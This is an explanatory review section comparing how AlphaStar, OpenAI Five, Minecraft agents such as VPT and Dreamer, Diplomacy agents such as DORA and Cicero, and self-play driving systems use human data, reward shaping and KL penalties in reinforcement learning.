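In *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a smaller version of AlphaStar and criticized the original's heavy use of human data. They argue that using the data in three ways makes an agent more likely to imitate human behavior than to explore new strategies. They ran no comparison to test this, and they describe their own version's final performance as not ideal.

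The objective gives their argument some support. As long as the penalty is active, training maximizes a mixture of winning and playing like people, and the policy that does best on that mixture may not be the one that wins most. The influence of AlphaStar's human data also could not fade in the usual way, because the data stayed in the objective until training ended.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) provides some experimental evidence from an agent built at Tencent, which resembled AlphaStar but trained on far less hardware. During RL the agent moved away from human build orders even though it earned rewards for following them. When the team kept all of these rewards on for a two-day run, the agent stayed closer to human play but improved much more slowly. The team went back to turning each reward on a quarter of the time, as AlphaStar had.

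Too much pressure to imitate people can therefore slow learning. But in AlphaStar's ablation, removing the penalty made the agent much weaker. The best amount of human influence is probably somewhere in between, and may fall as training goes on. Neither team tested gradually reducing the penalty to zero, which could have shown whether AlphaStar still needed it late in training.

Reports on AlphaStar's style are mixed. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who advised the project, found its play "unimaginably unusual", so the human data left room for novelty. But Han and colleagues found that in its games against people, it relied on the same four kinds of unit in every match between two Zerg players. They suggest that exploration may be difficult in this match-up, or that winning it may not require more variety.

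Their own first attempt had a similar problem. In AlphaStar's type of league, the agents settled on a handful of units within five days, even though they had started from human replays. The team restored variety partly by adding more human knowledge. They trained six extra agents to imitate replays that featured particular units or strategies, and wrote rules for a few critical moments, such as a rule to prepare anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. The final agent won nine of its ten games against two players ranked Master, the level just below Grandmaster.

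### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight, and the first to destroy the main building in the other's base wins. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a game with many of StarCraft II's difficulties. Much of the map is hidden, a match takes about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per match. At each decision it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. That is far more than in Go but far fewer than the 10^26 available to AlphaStar.

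According to OpenAI (2018), the system started from random weights and used neither human replays nor search. It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. In the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours they began to gather resources and fight over parts of the map, and after several days they consistently used basic human strategies.

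In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4%. Of its 7,215 wins, 3,140 were games that people abandoned, but only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it.

### What stood in for the replays

The most important substitute was reward shaping, in which the designer also rewards steps that usually lead to success. The OpenAI team chose these steps at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game.

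| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | +6 |
| Losing a hero | −1 |
| Destroying an enemy tower | +2.25 to +4.5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 |

A hero that happens to kill a weak enemy gains gold and is rewarded within seconds, so the agent can learn this step long before it can win a game. The researchers subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's reward so that the two sides could not both gain by cooperating. Because heroes earn much more late in the game, they also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. At 20 minutes, gaining 1,000 gold earned a reward of about 2.2 instead of 6.

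Like a demonstration, a shaped reward contains human knowledge about how to play, but it leaves the agent to work out the actions. Both can also pull training away from the real goal. OpenAI found that setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero raised its win rate against the unchanged version to about 55%. OpenAI believes training had missed this improvement because it barely changed the shaped reward.

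They also ran a small experiment without the shaping, rewarding the agent only for winning and losing. It learned much more slowly but still reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo. A hand-written bot that could defeat beginners scored about 105, and the version of the agent that beat OG scored 254. In an earlier one-on-one version of the game, training without shaping was about ten times slower and reached the level of semi-professionals.

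Agents could therefore begin learning Dota 2 without shaping, although OpenAI never showed that one could reach champion level without it. The game itself may have helped because, unlike StarCraft II, it gives each side a steady stream of computer-controlled soldiers that march on the enemy base and attack its buildings. These soldiers can move a game toward a result even when the heroes play badly.

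Hand-written rules alone decided which items a hero bought and in what order, which abilities it improved, and how a courier delivered its purchases. The team thanks the writer of popular Dota 2 guides for the item plans. During training, the system varied these plans by inserting items that people often bought for the same hero, and Berner and colleagues say this was the only place it used data from human games. They compare the scripts with AlphaStar's z, because a build order in StarCraft II involves similar decisions. Human players thus supplied much of the long-term plan in both systems, through replays for AlphaStar and rules for the Dota 2 system.

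The team randomized training conditions to help the agents explore. Roshan, a powerful monster, easily killed the agents early in training, so they would otherwise have learned to avoid it permanently. The team varied Roshan's health between zero and the full amount, which let weak agents sometimes win and discover the reward. They also varied the heroes' starting strength and assigned heroes to different parts of the map, with a penalty for leaving. In a later test, the map assignments made little difference.

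### Computing power and a fresh start

OpenAI Five also needed a great deal of experience, which OpenAI (2019) puts at about 45,000 years of play. It trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and used roughly 7 × 10^22 arithmetic operations.

AlphaStar took a very large amount of training despite its use of human data. The figures in the AlphaStar paper suggest that one agent would get through about 1,100 years of play in 44 days, at 50,000 steps a second, with steps 0.37 seconds apart and each used twice, and the league had 12 agents. Berner and colleagues write that AlphaStar matched or slightly exceeded the scale of their own Dota 2 project. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) gives a much lower figure of 200 years, which would make it look as if human replays had greatly reduced the play needed.

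One of OpenAI's experiments also bears on whether a poor start can hold a system back. While training the original agent, the team changed the game version, the network and the training settings many times, carrying over the old weights each time. After the match against OG, they trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights with the final setup. Rerun used about 20% as much computation and won more than 98% of its games against the original agent. Berner and colleagues report that the original had levelled off at a lower skill level than Rerun reached.

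Neither agent had learned from human games, so human bias can't explain the difference. Carrying over old weights may itself make a network harder to improve, whatever data they were trained on, though Rerun also had a better training schedule from the beginning. The effect of old weights is therefore another possible explanation for the gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

### Comparing the two games

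OpenAI Five shows that an agent can learn to play a long game with hidden information at world-champion level without copying people. Learning from scratch is therefore not limited to games like Go, where AlphaGo Zero could see the whole board and search ahead using the exact rules. OpenAI Five also shows that rewards for partial progress can largely replace demonstrations when designers know what progress looks like.

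OpenAI Five's success without human replays doesn't show that AlphaStar could have done without them. OpenAI Five played with 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. A version trained with 25 heroes reached about the top 5% of players but did not improve fast enough to be ready for the match against OG. AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II with all three races, saw the map through a movable camera as people do, and had a limit on how fast it could act.

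It would be informative to swap the two methods, but nobody has reported a full-length AlphaStar run with shaped rewards and no replays, or an OpenAI Five run that started by imitating people. The first would test whether StarCraft II really requires human data, and the second whether human data speeds up learning in Dota 2 or lowers the final level. The existing runs provide strong evidence about how training can start, but very little about whether human data is harmful in the end.

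No published system appears to have reached top-level play in the full game of StarCraft II without human data. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described an agent that trained only against itself and scripted opponents, but tested it against the built-in bots. The later systems that Zhang and colleagues list mostly refine AlphaStar's league, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a recent survey of RL in games, still uses AlphaStar as its main StarCraft example. Some researchers have moved on to language models. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), for example, a model makes the high-level decisions but does not handle the detailed control of units. Such models have already learned from human text, so they can't show what is possible without human data.

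## Minecraft: finding diamonds with and without human video

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played different games, which makes their use of human data hard to compare. In Minecraft, several teams have attempted the same task, obtaining a diamond, some with human recordings and some without.

Minecraft players explore a randomly generated world of one-meter blocks, gather materials and craft them into tools. A new player starts with nothing and must break a tree into logs, then craft the logs into planks and sticks to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe lets the player mine stone for a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe lets them mine iron ore, which they smelt into ingots in the furnace to make an iron pickaxe. The iron pickaxe can mine the diamonds deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get diamonds, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard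 actions at 20 a second.

Random play seldom completes even the first step, breaking off a log, which requires holding the attack button for about three seconds, or 60 actions in a row. A policy that attacked half the time would do this about once in 10^18 tries, even if the player was already facing a tree.

### VPT: labeling online video

People have posted a vast amount of Minecraft video online, but the videos show only the screen, and behavior cloning also needs the player's actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe how a team at OpenAI worked around this:

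1. Paid contractors played the game while the team recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. About 2,000 hours of this play served as labeled data.
2. The team trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. On new recordings it got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. They found about 270,000 hours of online video, filtered out unsuitable footage, and used the model to label the remaining 70,000 hours.
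4. They trained a policy to imitate the labeled videos, which took nine days on 720 GPUs.
5. They trained it further on videos that showed the start of a new game.
6. They improved the result with RL.

Labeling actions is easier than playing because the labeling model can use later frames. If a block of wood cracks and disappears, the player was probably holding the attack button. A policy has to choose the action before it sees the result, so it must also learn what players tend to want. Baker and colleagues found that the labeling model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained to imitate the same recordings. Their later tests suggest that 100 hours of labeled play would have been enough.

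Imitating the 70,000 hours of video produced a weak player. It could chop trees and make planks, but it built only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

### RL from the imitator and from random weights

For the RL stage, the team set the harder goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes and rewarded the agent for each item it obtained along the way. Training ran for about 1.3 million games, or 194,000 hours of play.

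| Start of RL | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost nothing; it never gathered logs reliably |
| Imitation of all the videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| The same, plus early-game videos | Diamonds in almost 20% of games, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, without a penalty for drifting from the imitator | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

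People given the same goal obtained diamonds in 15% of games and the pickaxe in 12%. RL therefore brought the agent to about human level at finding diamonds, although the imitation-trained policy it started from could not make iron tools.

The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so they added no new information. Training on them again only made the policy more likely to do what people do at the start of a game, and it built 2.5 times as many crafting tables. That was enough for RL to go from making no iron ingots to finding diamonds. As in the 20-step example in the first section, a modestly better start made later rewards reachable.

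The run in the last row lacked the KL penalty that AlphaStar also used, and its progress stopped after about 100,000 games. Baker and colleagues added this penalty to counter catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. For example, the imitating policy was trained on video of people smelting iron and may have kept some ability to do so. But an agent that is still learning to chop trees gets no reward from that ability, and each update to the weights can damage it. The skill may be gone by the time the agent has iron ore. As in AlphaStar's ablation, a warm start helped far more when training kept the policy close to the starting policy.

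### DreamerV3: no recordings, easier controls

DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without any human data. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, built it around a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. Three kinds of learning run side by side:

1. The agent plays the game and stores the images, actions and rewards.
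2. The world model learns to compress each image into a short code and to predict the next code and reward from the action taken.
3. Starting from stored moments, the policy practices inside the world model for about 16 steps at a time. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come later, and training makes actions with better predicted results more likely.

DreamerV3 can practice many times from one real moment, and its world model learns from every image, even when the reward is zero. In tests on 14 tasks, its performance depended more on learning to reconstruct observations than on learning to predict rewards. This helps an agent use rare rewards once it has found them.

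All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run used one GPU for nine days. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that the player found diamonds in only 0.4% of games at the end of training, though the rate was still rising. Each game lasted 30 minutes or until the player died.

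People helped the agent in other ways. It received a reward of 1 for each of 12 items leading to the diamond, once per game, and could read its inventory as numbers. The team reduced the controls to 25 actions and let the agent craft an item with a single command, while VPT had to drag items around a menu with the mouse. The team also made blocks break within a few steps.

Hafner and colleagues sped up block breaking because an untrained agent would almost never hold a button long enough to break a block. They calculate that a random policy with 25 actions, which had to hold one button for 400 steps, would succeed about once in 10^560 tries. They call this behavior "impossible to discover from scratch without priors of how humans use computers". They consider holding a button a side issue, and suggest that an agent could instead learn how long to repeat each action. Still, the change spared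 DreamerV3 from having to learn long button holds, which VPT had learned from human video.

The easier controls probably explain much of the difference between DreamerV3 and VPT's failed run from random weights. Hafner and colleagues ran three standard RL algorithms without world models on the same simplified game. These algorithms averaged rewards of 5.1 to 7.1, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3, and the better ones reached the iron pickaxe. So ordinary RL could get well past the first log once the controls were easier. The world model mattered more for the last step, finding a diamond, which none of the three managed.

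### Dreamer 4: practice inside recorded play

DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from human recordings and never played the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, chose this restriction with robots in mind, because letting a half-trained robot experiment can be slow and unsafe. Their choice is therefore not evidence that imitation is more than a temporary aid, or that human data leads to better final performance.

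The training data was 2,541 hours of the contractors' play, released by OpenAI. A world model was first trained to predict the next frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. The same network was then trained to predict which actions people took in each of 20 tasks, such as mining iron, and which moments completed a task. Finally, the policy was trained by RL inside the world model.

Dreamer 4 used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and followed a fixed list of tasks. In 1,000 games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. VPT's policy before RL had also learned without playing, but it got little further than making sticks. VPT imitated 70,000 hours of video, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. Hafner and colleagues give the ratio as 100 because they count all the video OpenAI found.

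Dreamer 4 relied on human recordings for more than learning how the game works. They also supplied its starting policy, by behavior cloning, and the reward model that scored its imagined practice. During RL, another KL penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy of the cloned one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, compares this recipe to the one used to train language models.

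Practice in the world model improved on the cloned policy, especially at the harder steps, and made the agent faster. But Hafner and colleagues' comparison does not include an agent that started from random weights inside the finished world model. Such a run would show how far an agent can get with knowledge of how the game works but no examples of what to do.

They did test how much the world model depended on knowing the players' actions, by training it on all the video but including the actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of how closely its predictions matched real frames, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. Most of what it learned about the game could therefore come from video alone.

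### What to do and how the world responds

Recordings of a skilled player contain two kinds of knowledge, which can be separated mathematically. Given the frames so far, the probability that the player takes a certain action and then sees a certain next frame is

P(action) × P(next frame | action).

Imitation copies P(action), which describes what players do, while a world model learns P(next frame | action), which describes how the world responds. That response doesn't depend on what the player is trying to achieve, so an agent could use the model to find strategies that no player in the recordings tried. But the model is reliable only where the recordings provide enough examples. DreamerV3 could correct its world model by trying things in the real game, but Dreamer 4 could not, which is one reason to keep Dreamer 4's policy close to human play.

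The same probability can also be written as

P(next frame) × P(action | next frame).

In Minecraft, P(next frame) describes what a skilled player would see next, and P(action | next frame) identifies the action that would bring it about. Ryu, Chen and colleagues used this split to build an agent called Mirror in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026). A large video model, pretrained on general video and then trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video, generates the next moments of competent play. A separate network predicts which keys would produce them.

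When this second network learned from recorded key presses, Mirror obtained diamonds in 7 of 128 games, or 5.5%. That is almost eight times Dreamer 4's rate of 7 in 1,000, although both rates are based on few successes. Mirror's video model was also much larger and had learned from far more video, so the new split may not explain all of the improvement.

In another version, the second network started from random weights and learned by playing, with no recorded actions and no rewards. At first it pressed the wrong keys, but each attempt showed how those keys changed the screen. When the agent got stuck, the video model's next step stayed the same until a random variation in the keys achieved it, so the agent had to discover only one new step at a time. After 140 hours of play, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games using the ordinary controls. DreamerV3 made one in 1.7% after the same amount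 of play, even though it had rewards and simpler controls.

This version never found a diamond. Ryu and colleagues explain that its mistakes put it in situations people rarely get into, and that their video model had been trained on only a few hours of play for each of the later steps. When they replaced the video model's proposals with frames from VPT's RL-trained policy, the agent found diamonds after about 80 hours. The agent could learn the controls by itself, so it apparently lacked knowledge of what to do late in the game. People also supplied some of that knowledge directly, through hand-written rules that chose the next goal based on the agent's inventory and health.

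| System | What human recordings taught | Play during training | Controls | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with RL | What to do and which keys to press | 194,000 hours | Ordinary | Almost 20%, in 10 minutes |
| DreamerV3 | Nothing | 1,400 hours | Simplified | 0.4%, in up to 30 minutes |
| Dreamer 4 | How the world responds, what to do and what counts as success | None | Ordinary | 0.7%, in 60 minutes |
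| Mirror, with recorded keys | What to do, how the world responds and which keys to press | None | Ordinary | 5.5%, in 60 minutes |
| Mirror, without recorded keys | What to do and how the world responds | 140 hours | Ordinary | None, in 60 minutes |

Human text can also teach an agent what to do. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose coding agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours. Their instructions contained no strategy, so they probably knew the recipes and the order of steps from pretraining. They didn't have to learn the controls, because they wrote programs that called ready-made commands for walking, digging and crafting.

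None of these systems has obtained a diamond with the ordinary controls and no human data. That doesn't prove human data is necessary, because DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without human recordings when the controls were easier, and an agent that learned to hold down buttons might not need the easier controls. The results are even weaker evidence about whether human data does harm. VPT has by far the highest success rate in the table, but it had about 140 times as much live practice as DreamerV3, and nobody has trained DreamerV3 for that long or started it from human data.

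## Diplomacy and driving: acting among people

In most of the systems described so far, the agent faced an opponent or, as in Minecraft, acted more or less alone. Driving in traffic and building an alliance are different because success depends on the habits and expectations of other people. An agent may then need human data to learn those habits and expectations, which is a separate purpose from getting learning started.

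### Opponents and partners

Go and StarCraft II are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Dota 2 is one too if each team counts as one player. Self-play in such games aims at an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option with probability one third, which gives an average result of zero against anyone. At an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the opponent is already keeping the player's result as low as possible, so an agent that has found such a strategy can't do worse on average against a different opponent and doesn't need to know whom it will meet.

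This guarantee disappears when the other player is a partner. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass safely and each gets a reward of 1. If they choose differently, they crash and get 0. When a share p of drivers keeps right, the expected rewards are

p for keeping right, and 1 − p for keeping left.

Self-play starts with p, the probability that an agent keeps right, near 0.5. If chance takes p to 0.52, keeping right earns slightly more, so training makes it more common, which raises its reward further until everyone keeps right. If chance takes p to 0.48 instead, the same process ends with everyone keeping left. Both outcomes are equilibria with a perfect score, but an agent from the second run would collide with oncoming drivers in France, where people keep right. More self-play would strengthen the habit, because nothing in the simulation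 indicates which side the French use.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found that separate training runs of a simple traffic game with ten agents settled on different sides of the road, and that agents from incompatible runs did badly together. They then gave each new agent a few recorded actions from the group it was about to join, and trained it to imitate them while it also learned by self-play. The new agents usually learned the group's convention. Imitating the same recordings without self-play wasn't enough, because they showed which convention to follow but covered too few situations to teach the whole task.

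The drivers in the example had a one in two chance of guessing correctly. With ten independent conventions of this kind, the chance of guessing all of them correctly would be about one in a thousand.

### Diplomacy without human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. They write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support works only if it matches that player's order exactly. Players need this help to make progress, although only one of them can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they must infer each other's intentions from the moves.

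Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA at Facebook, now Meta, with no human games and no rewards for partial progress. A player often has more than 10^20 possible moves in a turn, so one network proposes a small set for each player. A second network estimates the value of the positions that would follow, and the program calculates an approximate equilibrium among the proposed moves. Training adjusts the first network toward that equilibrium and the second toward the equilibrium's expected result, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. To find moves the first network has missed, the program changes a few neighboring orders in its best candidates and adds the altered moves that improve the result.

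In a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players. It won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is considerably harder to play. The players could practice against DORA beforehand. DORA was clearly superhuman, but a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time, so it hadn't reached an exact equilibrium.

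The same method gave very different results with seven players. The score depends on how many supply centers each player holds at the end, and seven equal players would average 14.3%. In the table, SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-started" agent used DORA's basic method but began with networks trained on human games. Its best version kept using the human-trained network to propose moves throughout the training games.

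| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

Copies of DORA easily beat a lone outsider, but a lone DORA among other players did worse than average, at 11%. A general lack of skill could explain that result, but not what happened when two DORA runs played each other. The runs differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably settled on different equilibria, much as some countries drive on the left and others on the right.

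### Staying close to human play

Starting training from human games helped only a little. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, retrained several agents with the same network design and tested them against a mixture of programs. DORA scored 13%, and a version that started from human games and then trained freely scored 15%. Both moved away from human play as training went on, and the second version lost most of what it had learned from the human data, which was a disadvantage in this game.

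The team's solution builds on a method called piKL, which keeps a frozen imitation of human play, τ, as an anchor. Each player in the calculation tries to

maximize E[r] − λ · D, where D = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

This is AlphaStar's KL penalty with the two policies in D swapped, and λ sets its strength. AlphaStar used the penalty mainly to help exploration, whereas piKL uses it to predict people and cooperate with them. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each move a probability proportional to

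τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where Q(a) is the expected reward of move a, given what the other players are likely to do. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%. If the moves are equally good, the exponentials cancel and the policy keeps the human 90–10 split. If B is better by 0.1 and λ is also 0.1, B rises to about 23%. With λ at 0.01, B rises to over 99.9%. A small λ therefore lets the agent correct human mistakes but still follow human habits where the reward is indifferent.

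In the two-driver example, both sides of the road are equally good at the start, when p = 0.5. If the human model keeps right 90% of the time, every copy of the agent starts to do the same. Keeping right then earns 0.9 and keeping left earns 0.1, so from that point the reward itself pushes p toward 1.

Planning in this way improved on imitation even without further training. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that, with λ at 0.1, the method predicted human Diplomacy moves as accurately as the imitating network and played much better.

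Bakhtin and colleagues then used piKL inside self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types, some with a high λ who play much like the human model and some with a low λ who mostly pursue reward. After the first turn, it plays with a very low λ. It therefore predicts that others will act like people, including some of their errors, without copying those errors. Against the mixture of programs, the two versions scored 28% and 29%, more than twice DORA's score.

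The team also organized a tournament of 200 games, with one program and six people in each. The 62 people ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included a program, but not which player it was. The ranking covers the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 162 | 25% |
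| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% |

BRBot had trained against players that closely followed the human model, so it learned to respond to human habits without having to adopt them. Each program's margin of error is about four percentage points, too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or even than BRBot. The gap between these three programs and DORA is much clearer. DORA's method had beaten top players in the two-player game, but it was only about average when playing among six people.

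### Cicero and the convention of language

Language is an extreme case of a convention, because almost any sound or string of letters could stand for any meaning. Agents that learn to communicate through self-play have no reason to arrive at English. Even a model that starts with English can drift from ordinary usage under RL. One example is the unreadable reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model covered in the next section.

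Meta's agent Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by private message. It combined piKL planning with a language model trained on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from human games (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). The planner chose moves for Cicero and its partner, and the language model wrote a message to fit them. The planner then used the partner's reply to update its prediction of what that person would do. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once. Human data gave Cicero both a language it shared with the other players and a way to judge which promises they were likely to keep.

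### Driving without human logs

Most research on learned driving has relied on large collections of recorded human driving, but *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used none. The team, at Apple, built a simulator called GIGAFLOW, in which one policy controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. The agents drove 1.6 billion km and gained about 9,500 years of experience in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million km, this would cost under $8,000.

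The agents avoided the two-driver problem because people had specified which way to drive. The simulator's maps gave the direction of each lane, and one of the nine parts of the reward encouraged agents to follow it. Other parts penalized collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light. The team also used mirrored copies of the maps, which presumably taught the policy to use the map to find the correct side of the road instead of always keeping to the same side. GIGAFLOW therefore relied on rules written by people instead of recordings of human driving, much as OpenAI Five had used shaped rewards.

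Many driving habits are harder to write down, such as how large a gap another driver will leave. To cover these, the team varied how the agents drove. Each agent received its own random mixture of reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of agents sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked without warning. No agent could see what kind of driver it was dealing with, so each had to learn to cope with all of them.

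The resulting policy beat the best specialized programs on three standard driving benchmarks. In one based on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. But simple rule-based programs controlled the other cars in these benchmarks, even where the cars followed routes that people had driven. The team also reports an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but in traffic made up entirely of the policy's own copies. DORA agents also get along well with each other, so this figure is weak evidence of safety among people.

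*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a later attempt to follow GIGAFLOW, encountered this problem. Its policies, trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, fell short of GIGAFLOW on two benchmarks, likely in part because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also ignored stop signs and found ways around the intended rule at traffic lights, so conventions were only part of the problem.

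### Thirty minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data it takes to steer self-play toward human habits. Their reward was only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained a small network to imitate a set amount of human driving, then froze it. Next, they trained a new policy from random weights by self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the frozen imitator. Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU and covered about 63 years of simulated driving.

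The team compared this with self-play alone and with SMART, a leading imitation method, trained on varying amounts of driving up to the full 52-day Waymo dataset, about 2,500 times as much as 30 minutes. In the main test of human compatibility, the policy drove one car through recorded scenes while all the other road users repeated their recorded movements. These replayed drivers can't react and may hit the policy's car from behind, so the team separately counted the collisions that the policy caused.

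| Training | Human driving used | Collisions among its own copies | At-fault collisions among replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Self-play alone | None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% |
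| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the self-play policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and increasing the data to 30 hours did not reduce them further. We would expect this from the argument from conventions. Self-play had already taught the policy to control a car and avoid obstacles, so it needed the recordings only to learn which of many workable driving styles people use.

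The remaining collisions were also milder. Among the best policies, 23% of at-fault collisions from self-play alone involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 2% with the penalty. The score for how closely behavior resembles recorded traffic rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data. SMART scored 0.755, even though it crashed more often.

Part of the improvement may come from less rushing rather than from conventions. RL usually weights early rewards more than late ones, so policies trained by self-play alone rushed to their destinations, taking 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for policies also trained with the penalty. A designer could discourage rushing directly, as GIGAFLOW's reward partly did. The study therefore shows that a little human data can replace a carefully designed reward, but not that self-play with such a reward would be equally incompatible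 with people.

The human data also had a drawback. Among replayed drivers, the policy trained with 30 minutes of data left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for self-play alone. Its at-fault collision rate also rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% on 200 especially difficult scenes. The policies learned to imitate only 30 minutes of driving, but the starting positions and destinations for all the self-play came from Waymo's recordings, so even the baseline labeled "none" learned in scenes taken from human traffic.

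Other driving researchers have combined self-play with human data. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a large model of human driving as the anchor. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extended self-play to policies that drive from camera images, without imitating human routes, and achieved strong benchmark results. The paper still predicts that the most capable policies on real roads will probably use both self-play and human data. But new places may not always require new recordings of human driving. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, adapted driving policies to another city through self-play on its map, with no demonstrations from that city.

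### Practice among people

In these cases, human data supplies information about the people the agent will deal with. An agent can't learn this by practicing alone, because people could behave in many different ways in the same simulation. A faster computer would have let DORA play more games against itself, but those games would still have contained no evidence about human allies. Unlike the need for help with exploration, this need for human data doesn't shrink with more training.

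An agent could also get this information by practicing among people. In the two-driver example, a single crash would reveal which side the others use. The agent would learn this without a demonstration, from the results of its own actions, as Sutton recommends. The argument from conventions therefore shows that an agent needs contact with people, but not that it needs to imitate them.

In an experiment close to this, Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents directly among replayed human drivers. The agents caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with such drivers, a lower rate than any policy in the table above. They did worse among copies of themselves, at 0.8% to 1.2%, perhaps because they had never practiced with drivers who react. The replayed traffic was also a record of human behavior, so the experiment replaced imitation with another use of human data.

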